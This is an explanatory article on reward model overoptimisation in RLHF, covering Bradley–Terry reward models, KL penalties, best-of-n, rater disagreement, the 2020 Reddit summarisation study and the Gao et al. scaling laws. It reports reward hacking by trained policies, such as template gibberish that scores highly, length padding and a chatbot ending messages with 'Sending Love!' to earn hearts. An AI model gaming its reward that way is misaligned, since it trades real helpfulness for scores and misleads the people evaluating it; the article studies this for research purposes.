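# Reward model overoptimisation and the gap between a single learned reward and human judgments

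## How many people's judgments become one score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's opinions of their answers. Raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will choose, and training then pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. The best-known failure is reward model overoptimisation, in which the learned score keeps rising while people come to like the answers less. A separate problem is that raters disagree, sometimes for good reasons, and a single score for each answer doesn't show which raters preferred it.

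OpenAI used the method to turn its GPT-3 model into InstructGPT, a family of models that follow written instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. The method is still in use. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the later stages of training, includes reinforcement learning against a publicly available reward model instead of one trained on new raters' judgments.

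### From comparisons to a trained model

The process starts with a language model already trained on demonstrations, which are good answers that people wrote. Researchers call such a model a policy because it defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The version before optimisation is the reference policy. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations and ranked the model's outputs. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

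Next comes the reward model, which gives each response a single number. Raters supply choices and no numbers, so something has to connect the two, and the usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It makes the chance that a rater prefers response a to response b, for a prompt x, depend only on the difference between their scores r:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

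Equal scores mean a 50% chance. A one-point lead means 73%, a three-point lead 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until the choices that raters actually made come out as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising

loss = −E[ log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) ) ]

where E is the average over all comparisons in the data. The loss is near zero when the preferred response leads by a wide margin and grows with the margin when it trails. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, calls this logistic regression on reward differences. It follows that a raw score means nothing by itself: add five points to every response to a prompt and no predicted preference changes.

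In the last step the score becomes the target. It is now the proxy reward, a stand-in for the gold reward, which is the judgment that really matters: human ratings or, in simulations, the verdict of a larger reward model that plays the part of the humans. The policy π trains to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where y is a response from π, and π₀ is the reference policy. The second term subtracts a penalty for drifting away from π₀. Its measure of drift is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

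KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[ ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ], with y drawn from π

To calculate the divergence, we draw responses from the new policy, divide each one's new probability by its original probability, and average the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is measured in nats, and zero means the policy hasn't changed. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a simple example. If a policy keeps only the responses in some subset, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the subset's original probability. A policy that gives only its original top 1% of responses therefore has a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

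The coefficient β sets the price of drift. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave two reasons for charging one. The penalty deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps responses close to those that the reward model saw in training. The objective also has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

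with Z(x) there only to make the probabilities sum to one. To see why, rearrange the objective: it equals −β · KL(π ‖ π*) plus a constant, and that is greatest when π and π* coincide. So the ideal end point contains no response that the reference policy could not already give. Optimisation only reweights them, and β decides how sharply. Take two responses that the reference policy gives equally often and whose scores differ by one point. With β = 1 the higher-scoring one becomes 2.7 times as common as the other; with β = 0.1, about 22,000 times. The arithmetic is the same whether the one-point lead is an error or the honest verdict of 73% of raters.

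Real training runs only approximate this solution, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) that changes the policy in small steps. The penalty also doesn't guarantee real improvement. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, so that a few responses score far too high, some policies can earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no better than the reference policy. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, the best policy under the penalty does improve true quality.

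### Choosing the best of n

There is a simpler way to optimise against a score, which leaves the language model itself untouched. Draw n responses from the reference policy, score them all, and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. This is best-of-n sampling, and researchers like it for experiments because its divergence from the reference policy has a simple formula:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

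Each response has a rank u between 0 and 1, which is the probability that a response drawn from the reference policy scores lower. The rank of a single draw is uniformly distributed, while the rank of the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence of the best-of-n distribution from the reference policy is the mean logarithm of that density over best-of-n draws, ln n + (n − 1)·E[ln u]. Since E[ln u] is −1/n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

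For n = 2 the result is 0.693 − 0.5, or 0.19 nats. For n = 100 it is 4.605 − 0.99, or 3.62 nats. Drift grows slowly, so going from 100 draws to 10,000 adds only 4.6 nats.

Many papers have used the formula as an exact equality. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. At most, best-of-n can make the good answer certain, so the KL divergence from the reference policy never exceeds ln 2 (0.69 nats), while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to exact when the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the n draws, as with long free-form text. They also showed that the selected response scores higher than a fresh draw from the reference policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time,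 which is 67% for n = 2 and 99% for n = 100.

### Ten raters, one number

All of this assumes a single r. Liu and colleagues explain that this means every annotator shares the same preference mechanism, so it makes no difference who gave which label. If annotators do differ, the fitted model can only treat their differences as noise around one common preference.

Suppose ten people compare answers A and B, and six always choose A while four always choose B. In a second group of ten, each person chooses A 60% of the time. If each comparison goes to a random member of the group and the names are removed, both groups produce datasets in which A wins 60% of the time. For either dataset, the loss is lowest when the reward model scores A above B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. That difference accurately describes the preferences of everyone in the second group but no one in the first.

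A third group would fit just as well, with two people who always choose A and eight who see no difference but toss a coin because the form does not let them say so. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved that no test on anonymous forced choices can tell such groups apart, so a better reward model trained on the same data would not help. Asking the same person twice does help. In the divided group, two labels from one person always agree, while labels from two randomly chosen people disagree 48% of the time. Among the waverers, two labels disagree 48% of the time whether they come from one person or two. Adding a "no preference" button identifies the people who would otherwise toss a coin.

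The proof assumes that a person's two answers are independent, so a rater who remembers the first answer would seem more consistent than they are. It also concerns how much people disagree about a single question. Recovering the full distribution of preferences is harder. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) restates a result that, when raters vary, pairwise comparisons cannot identify this distribution and rankings of three or more responses are necessary.

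### When the score stops tracking approval

Overoptimisation occurs when proxy reward keeps rising while gold reward falls, typically after both have risen for a while. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a reward model in place of the human judges.

The general idea comes from monetary policy, where the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it to steer the economy. Lambert recounts in *Over Optimization* that this later became the popular form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. A reward model learns a pattern of this kind, between features of a response and people's approval of it. The pattern may hold well enough among ordinary responses but break down once training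 optimises for the highest score.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example. Three responses have true acceptabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and levels of an irrelevant quality of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. The flawed reward weights acceptability at 60% and the irrelevant quality at 40%, so the rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The worst response is rare under the reference policy, so the reward looks sound because better answers score higher among those usually seen. But the worst response has the top score by 0.02 points. With β = 0.002, optimisation multiplies its odds against the best response by about 22,000, so it can become the more likely of the two even if it was rare at first.

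Overoptimisation resembles overfitting, and people often confuse them. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples, so it does well on those but badly on fresh examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy also scores well on fresh prompts, as measured by the proxy reward. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, found nearly identical rewards on training and test prompts, in experiments where long training against a proxy could still lower the gold reward. Lambert, in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, describes overfitting as a generalisation problem and overoptimisation as a measurement problem. That is right about the policy, but one common reason for the bad measurement is that the reward model itself generalises poorly to responses unlike those in its training data.

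### Two gaps

Even a perfect measurement of average opinion would leave out how individuals differ from that average. The estimation gap is the difference between the proxy reward and average human judgment. The aggregation gap is the difference between average or majority judgment and the judgments of the individuals behind it. In the earlier example, six people want A and four want B. A reward model that puts A ahead by exactly 0.41 points has no estimation gap, but a policy that always answers A still gives four people out of ten the answer they like less. More data shrinks the estimation gap but doesn't change which answer those four people get.

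*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a hypothetical case with higher stakes, in which a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of them from high-income families. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This benefits most users slightly but does much more harm to the students who needed the grant. The paper calls the rater's income "hidden context" because it affects the labels but isn't given to the reward model. It also proves that, with enough data on uniformly chosen pairs, the fitted scores rank responses by their average win rate against all the others, a voting rule known as the Borda count.

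If the gold reward is an average of human ratings, a growing estimation gap can eventually lower it, and new ratings will show the drop. The average may not reveal the other gap, because it can hold steady or even rise while a policy drifts towards the majority's taste.

### What "held-out" can mean

Researchers check a reward against held-out human judgments, ratings that played no part in training it. The phrase covers three different checks.

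The most common test of a reward model uses held-out comparisons of the same kind as its training data. The model's accuracy is the share of these pairs that it orders correctly, and most benchmarks report this figure.

Another check is to use raters who produced none of the training data. Ouyang and colleagues found that these raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had produced it, and that the reward model was only about three percentage points less accurate on raters outside its training group. They called the experiment preliminary and described their models as aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers. The evidence is weaker still without new raters. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same workforce that trained it, because training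 rewards the model for exploiting quirks of the labelling process.

The most direct check for overoptimisation uses new responses from the optimised policy. Accuracy on held-out pairs predicts overoptimisation poorly because optimisation changes which responses occur. An error on a response that occurs once in a million draws barely affects a benchmark score, but if the reward model greatly overestimates that response, the exp(r/β) factor can make it common.

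Razin and colleagues measured part of this, using another reward model to simulate the human judge. A reward model trained only on a standard dataset ordered 76.2% of that dataset's pairs correctly, but only 58.7% of pairs from the policy it was about to train. One trained on the policy's own outputs ordered 63.0% of the dataset's pairs correctly and 66.0% of the policy's. The model that did better on the standard dataset was therefore less accurate on the policy's outputs. These outputs were from before any optimisation.

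*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) reprints figures from Stiennon and colleagues in which a reward model with 1.3 billion parameters agreed with labelers on 67.5% of pairs in the test set where it did best, but on 57.4% of pairs from a policy trained on human feedback. Some of that drop may occur simply because two samples from one good policy are hard to tell apart.

A reward model's accuracy partly predicts the quality of the policy optimised against it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise and used each in turn in place of the human judge to evaluate the others. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, but models of similar accuracy could still produce quite different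 policies. Measuring accuracy on responses from the unoptimised policy did not reliably improve the prediction, which would make sense if the damaging errors occur on responses that only optimisation produces.

*R-Align* (2026) trained the same language model separately with two reward models that had comparable scores on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but only one policy kept improving. The other's average score across general, science, coding and instruction-following tests collapsed.

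Such a collapse does not always happen. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) logged all 25,600 responses in each training run and found that its average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. But its questions had an answer key, so checking each new response took almost no effort, whereas checking for human approval requires going back to ask people.

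## Reddit summaries judged by human raters, 2020

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. They optimised several of the models to different degrees against one learned reward, then had paid raters judge the summaries. This was an early test of overoptimisation using human judgments, and few similar tests have followed.

Users of the discussion site Reddit often end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". The researchers used these summaries as a baseline. They kept 123,169 posts whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. About two thirds of these posts were about relationships. They measured a policy by its approval rate, the share of its summaries that raters preferred to the poster's own. A rate of 50% means that raters preferred each equally often.

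### Teaching raters what a good summary is

In an earlier OpenAI project, raters had often given high marks to summaries that the researchers thought were average. According to *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's own account of its 2020 study, the team responded by hiring about 80 contractors, paying them by the hour, answering their questions in a shared chat room and talking to them on video calls. New contractors first labelled a shared set of summaries, and the team kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. It later dismissed the lowest performers.

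For the main task, a rater first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what each seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities. The rater then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. The team collected 64,832 comparisons this way. Most pairs went to a single rater. When several people judged the same pair, they agreed 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On one subset, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

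### Approval rises, then falls

To test overoptimisation, Stiennon and colleagues used PPO to train policies against a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, varying only β, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the reference policy. The policy drifted 3.8 nats with β = 0.10, 9.4 nats with β = 0.07 and 19.0 nats with β = 0.05, so halving β made it drift five times as far. The most extreme policy drifted 250 nats. If a model drifted that far by keeping only a fixed subset of its original answers, it would have to keep fewer than one in 10^108.

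The Bradley–Terry formula converts a difference in reward into a predicted approval rate, so the researchers could plot predicted and actual approval on the same graph. Approval rose under light optimisation. With further optimisation, it fell below the prediction and then began to drop, until the reward model was "anti-correlated with human preferences", meaning that the higher it scored a policy's summaries, the less raters liked them.

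The paper plots this curve without tabulating its points, but OpenAI reports that the best samples, at the top of the curve, had roughly the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the posters' own summaries. Very few human-written summaries score above that level, so any higher score is largely a guess about text that people seldom write.

The summaries from the 250-nat policy are bizarre. One poster, aged 28, had asked whether it was too late to take up gymnastics. A normally optimised policy gave a readable summary, though it oddly suggested that living in San Jose might be the obstacle. The overoptimised policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", described the harm to his fitness and studies, and ended with a plea for someone to change this terrible "policy". Stiennon and colleagues printed eight such summaries,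 of posts on subjects including a broken fridge, a secretive girlfriend and a freeloading roommate. All eight convey the gist of the post, but they also all contain a run of three question marks, the phrase "negatively effecting", a misspelling of "thought", the word "dumbass" and a plea for help. The policy had converged on one template that the reward model scored highly almost regardless of the subject.

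ROUGE, a long-used measure of summary quality, fails in the same way as learned rewards. It counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one. Stiennon and colleagues optimised both kinds of score by best-of-n, with n as high as 2,048, and asked raters to judge the top-scoring summaries. Raters' approval peaked sooner under ROUGE than under the learned reward, and at a much lower level. ROUGE matched raters' preferences on about 57% of pairs from a supervised model but only about 50%, no better than chance, on pairs from a policy trained on human feedback. On the policy's pairs, the larger reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, matched raters' preferences 62% of the time. Two raters agreed with each other about 60% of the time, with a standard error of six points, so there was little room to do better.

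Even with 2,048 draws, best-of-n sampling moves a policy at most 6.6 nats, a small fraction of the distance PPO covered. But the two distances aren't directly comparable, because at the same average reward, raters found best-of-n and PPO summaries about equally good although the PPO policy had drifted further. The same number of nats can therefore mean mild optimisation with PPO and fairly strong optimisation with best-of-n.

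### What the reward model had learned wrongly

The reward model's clearest error was that it often failed to prefer improved summaries when they were shorter than the originals. The researchers asked raters to improve existing summaries with small edits, then had other raters choose between the old and new versions without knowing which was which. When the edit made the summary longer, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher 89.2% of the time, and people chose it 88.6% of the time. When the edit made the summary shorter, the figures in the paper's main text are 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people, while an appendix table gives 66.0% and 76.2% for what seems to be the same test.

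According to OpenAI, the raters also tended to prefer longer summaries, so the policies learned to write up to the maximum length allowed. To measure this effect, the team fitted a logistic regression that predicted raters' choices from the policy's identity and the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, then set the lengths equal. The larger policy's approval rate dropped from 70% to 65%, so most of the improvement didn't come from length. The 48-token limit also left the policies little room to exploit the bias.

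Some length bias seems to arise independently of raters' preferences. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on a public dataset of chatbot conversations after swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on a growing share of the pairs. With the original labels, the correlation between a response's length and its reward was 0.16. With half the labels swapped, which leaves no information about raters' preferences, it rose to 0.39. Reward models apparently rely more on length when the labels carry little information. This is worrying for any task on which raters often disagree, since a single score treats disagreement as noise.

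Stiennon and colleagues also found that their smaller reward model tended to favour summaries that asked for advice. They took posters' summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The model scored the unaltered summary higher only 34.3% of the time. Most of its training posts came from relationship and advice forums, where such an ending often fits. The "pls halp" at the end of the overoptimised summaries looks like a more extreme form of the same mistake, although nobody tested that directly.

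The larger reward model made this mistake much less often, scoring the unaltered summary higher 74.5% of the time. But when it compared a post's title with the same title written twice, it scored the single title higher only 58.4% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the smaller model.

The reward model's successes would not have made any of this obvious. When the researchers swapped who did what in a summary, even the smaller model scored the original higher about 93% of the time. Yet a reward model of the same size gave high scores to the gibberish about the gymnast.

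### How far the result reaches

The reward model behind the curve was an earlier version, but that probably doesn't explain the collapse. It was the same size as the smaller of the final models and had learned from about 47,000 comparisons, nearly three quarters of the eventual total. Extra labels also improved accuracy slowly. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

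The kind of summary used to train the reward model changed more. The early version's training data included samples from mildly optimised policies, none of which had drifted more than 3.2 nats from its starting point. The final version's data included thousands of pairs from policies that had drifted 9.4 and 19.0 nats. The final policies stopped at 18 nats for the smaller model and 14 for the larger, within the range that raters had covered. This may explain their success just as well as the better reward model does. The two explanations are hard to separate because Stiennon and colleagues didn't publish a PPO curve for the final reward models.

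Those final policies did succeed. Raters preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Although the study also reports gibberish, its main result is that moderate optimisation against a learned reward produced summaries that human raters judged to be better.

The study is much weaker evidence about disagreement between people. Raters agreed with one another 72% of the time across the Reddit training data, 66.9% on a set of news summaries, and about 60% on pairs from the larger human-feedback policy. The team mostly treated the remaining disagreement as error, with some justification. Taking the majority verdict of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, and researchers agreed with one another about 95% of the time after discussing a comparison. Much of the disagreement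 therefore came from hard comparisons and oversights, although discussion can also produce agreement by persuading people to adopt someone else's priorities.

Some of the disagreement among raters looks legitimate. In one example, a bride-to-be without a mother in her life was dreading a trip to try on wedding dresses and was also having trouble with her bridal party. One summary covered both worries but wrongly claimed that she had doubts about trying on dresses. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four raters chose the first and three chose the second. Both choices are defensible, since they depend on whether completeness or accuracy matters more in a summary.

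Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, looked for such cases in the same data. They found a pair of summaries of a post about a road trip that split 22 raters 11 to 11, and another on which all 22 agreed. They trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons each, chosen by how much raters agreed. The set with the least agreement produced the least accurate reward model. A mixture of easy and contested pairs produced the most accurate model, ahead of the set with the most agreement.

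The choice of pairs also changed which qualities the reward model's scores tracked. Gooding and Mansoor compared the scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. At the same early point in training, scores from the model trained on high-agreement pairs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with factual consistency but only 0.29 with coherence. For the model trained on the mixture, the correlations were 0.22 and 0.53. Keeping only the pairs on which everyone agrees may therefore reward a narrower idea of quality.

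Gooding and Mansoor mostly read low agreement as a sign that two summaries are close in quality. That is plausible for the road-trip pair, whose summaries are nearly alike, but an 11–11 split could also come from two groups with opposite tastes. Stiennon and colleagues trained and selected their raters to share the researchers' standards, so these raters are a poor sample for finding out how often an average hides such groups. The researchers cautioned against using their labels as a gold standard on questions where people differ about the right behaviour, and recommended hiring raters from the groups that a system will affect. The fall in their curve, however, is an estimation gap, since few people would prefer the gibberish summary of the gymnastics post.

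### Later curves with real raters

Few studies since 2020 have used human raters to measure how answers change as optimisation increases. One is *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), which *RePO* (2025), a paper on a training method, cites as its user-study evidence for overoptimisation. Dubois, Li and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters to follow general instructions, using 10,000 human comparisons and 16 crowdworkers. They then had people compare the answers with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model of the time. They increased optimisation by running more PPO steps, drawing more samples in best-of-n, and drawing more samples in a method that trains the policy on best-of-n winners. As proxy reward increased, the share of answers that people preferred to Davinci003's rose at first and then fell. The supervised starting point won 44% of comparisons and the best PPO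 policy won 55%. Answers also grew longer, from an average of 278 characters before optimisation to 570 with best-of-16.

The decline seen in 2020 therefore also occurs outside Reddit summaries and with raters other than OpenAI's contractors. Dubois and colleagues suspect that variability in human labels damages the reward model and so causes part of the decline. When they used a single GPT-4 prompt instead of people, both to label the training data and to judge the final outputs, approval did not fall. GPT-4 agreed with the human raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other, but the human labels were far more variable. Like OpenAI, Dubois and colleagues had selected raters who agreed with the researchers, in their case on more than 70% of test questions. A less selective panel would presumably have varied more.

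In the most notable recent test, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model to predict whether users of Meta's chatbot would react to a message with a heart. This "love" reward was given a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety, and users were randomly assigned to the three resulting policies, with at least a million prompts for each. Compared with the policy that had no love reward, hearts rose by 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 and by 28% at 0.3.

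This curve has only three points, all rising, so it shows no peak, but Han and colleagues still found problems with optimising the reward. The helpfulness score fell as the weight on love grew, and with too much optimisation the model began ending messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, and users often give one to end a conversation warmly, so a policy can collect more hearts by saying goodbye more often. The judges were real users, but a heart is a rough measure of answer quality, and the number of hearts can keep rising while the answers become less helpful.

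Most other recent work uses a model as the judge. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) both use a gold reward model. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) uses the Reddit summaries, but its judge is a "golden" reward model with a validation accuracy of 75.2%.

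Gao and colleagues observed that researchers had often seen overoptimisation but had not measured it carefully, because human preference data is expensive. Yet Dubois and colleagues report a price of $242 for people to evaluate one model on 805 instructions, which is modest by the standards of the field. At that rate, a curve with twenty points would cost $4,840. Speed may be the greater obstacle. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) says that people can't supply numerical scores quickly enough during training, and the 2026 study of reward hacking takes a measurement every 50 training steps. A reward model can produce thousands of scores before the next step begins, whereas a panel of raters may need days.

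## Simulated judges and the scaling laws of overoptimisation

The 2020 human ratings of summaries show that approval rose and then fell as optimisation increased, but not how the turning point depends on the reward model's size or the amount of data it was trained on. To find out, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters.

### A reward model in place of the raters

Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as a stand-in for human judges and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, so even the largest was half the size of the gold model. The researchers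 then optimised a policy, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" shifts every reward model's scores so that the reference policy averages zero, and scales the gold scores to a standard deviation of one. A gold reward of 0.5 therefore means half a standard deviation above the reference policy's average.

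### Two curves

Gold reward turned out to follow a simple formula for each method of optimisation. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. Then

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

where R is the gold reward and α and β are numbers fitted to the data. (This β has nothing to do with the penalty weight in the training objective, which unfortunately has the same symbol.) The square root is there because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. Roughly, α says how much each unit of distance is worth at first, and β says how quickly that value wears off.

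Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so gold reward peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. It returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is βd. Gold reward returns to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

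If α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, values chosen only for illustration, the gold reward under best-of-n peaks at 0.8 when d = 2. That corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about 147 draws per prompt.

| Draws per prompt | KL (nats) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 2 | 0.73 |
| 147 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 8,100 | 8 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16 | 0 |

The curve is quite flat near its peak. Stopping at 19 draws gives up only 9% of the best possible gain, so stopping early loses little when the exact peak is unknown. Going far past the peak is much worse, because both formulas fall without limit.

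For reinforcement learning, if α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 0.9 when d = 4.5 (20 nats) and falls back to its starting value by 148 nats.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, or about 6 nats. They then ran an experiment with up to 60,000 draws, or 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small amounts of optimisation. The alternatives they tried fixed this but either extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter. They also found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, although it grew roughly in proportion to d.

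Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach the peak and to pass it. The Reddit summaries had shown the same pattern. This may be because some changes to a policy's wording add KL divergence without affecting either reward. The two methods look more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward. Reinforcement learning still starts with a larger gap between the two rewards, but it eventually reaches a higher gold reward.

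### Why noise alone doesn't bend the curve

Noise in the proxy reward certainly has an effect, but in its simplest form it can't make gold reward fall. If the proxy reward is the gold reward plus random error, picking the highest scores partly means picking lucky errors. This is called regressional Goodhart, one of four kinds of Goodhart effect that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished in 2018.

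Suppose the proxy reward is X + Z, where X is the gold reward and Z is an independent error. If both are normally distributed with mean zero, the average gold reward of responses with proxy reward c is

E[X | X + Z = c] = c · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

When the error varies as much as the gold reward, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward. More noise reduces this gain but never makes it negative, so optimising a policy against the proxy keeps improving its gold reward, though by less than the proxy reward suggests. Gao and colleagues proved this for normal errors and, approximately, for small bounded ones.

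With heavy-tailed errors, gold reward can fall back to its starting level, but it can't fall any lower if the errors are independent of quality. Best-of-n and the ideal solution of the KL-penalised objective both give more weight to responses with higher proxy reward. When errors are independent of quality, a better response is at least as likely as a worse one to get a high score, so this reweighting can't favour worse responses on average.

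A decline in gold reward therefore requires either heavy-tailed errors or errors that depend on the response. Gao and colleagues thought the second kind was mainly responsible, in the form of extremal Goodhart, in which a pattern that holds for ordinary responses fails for extreme ones. For example, a proxy may keep rewarding length after longer answers stop being better. They had seen optimised policies write very long answers to questions that called for short ones.

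On this reading, β mostly measures the extremal effect, while the regressional effect shows up as the difference between α and the slope of the proxy reward. The reading is plausible, but their experiments didn't isolate either effect. Answer length can produce a third kind, causal Goodhart, because informative answers tend to be longer but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. This effect would look much like noise. The fourth kind is adversarial Goodhart, in which the policy deliberately manipulates the proxy. They judged their models too weak to do this, and warned against extrapolating the formulas to models capable of it.

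### What moves the peak

Larger proxies were more robust to overoptimisation. With the policy and the data fixed, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's size, roughly in line with its logarithm. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every proxy size, while β fell as size increased. Small changes in β matter because the position of the peak depends exponentially on α/β. In the illustrative case above, reducing β from 0.2 to 0.15 would move the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raise the gold reward there from 0.9 to 1.5.

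More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance, which gives a validation loss of ln 2, or 0.693. Training once on 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686. Training on the same comparisons four times lowered the loss only to 0.684 and left the gold reward of the optimised responses unchanged. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons, which is the same amount of training, gave a loss of 0.655.

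Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxy reward models with the same validation loss would withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of how they reached that loss, and found weak evidence for this. Wen and colleagues later found, however, that reward models of similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

In a comparison of only two policy sizes, the larger policy was no better at finding the proxy's mistakes. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward.

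Most surprisingly, the KL penalty, which is meant to prevent overoptimisation, did not change the gold reward that policies reached at a given distance from the initial policy. The penalty only made them stop drifting sooner, so it worked like ending the training run early. It also raised the proxy reward at a given distance, which widened the gap between the two rewards. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this might depend on their training settings, and they used no penalty in their other experiments.

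Another option is to pause training periodically, collect fresh labels on the policy's current responses and train a new proxy. If the coefficients stay the same each time and the distances add up, doing this over k rounds adds βd ln k to the final gold reward. At the peak of the illustrative reinforcement learning curve, two rounds instead of one would raise the gold reward from 0.9 to 1.5. Gao and colleagues didn't test the formula, and it can't hold for large k because it implies unlimited gains from ever smaller steps.

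### How much optimisation the data can support

The 2022 formulas don't say how α and β depend on the number of comparisons, because that relationship was too untidy to fit. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed a law that includes it. The achievable gain grows roughly as

√( min(log M, K) )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, meaning how far the policy may move from the reference policy.

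The law comes from a simplified model. There is a large pool of possible responses, with independent and normally distributed gold rewards of standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random fraction p of them relevant. The dataset records which response won in each of M pairs. Aouad and colleagues proved that no method of using these data can gain more than

σ √( 2 · min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

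The bound is the lower of two limits. The first is that a policy that stays within K nats can't gain more than σ√(2K), even if it knows every reward exactly. The second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the best guess for any other response is that it is average, so a policy can do no better than choose the best relevant response in the dataset. There are at most 2pM relevant responses on average, and the best of N normal draws exceeds the mean by about σ√(2 ln N). They also proved that, with a well-chosen set of pairs, a proxy can come within a factor of about √2 of the bound when M and K are large.

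Data have sharply diminishing returns under this law. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises √(ln M) by only about 40%, from 2.5 to 3.6.

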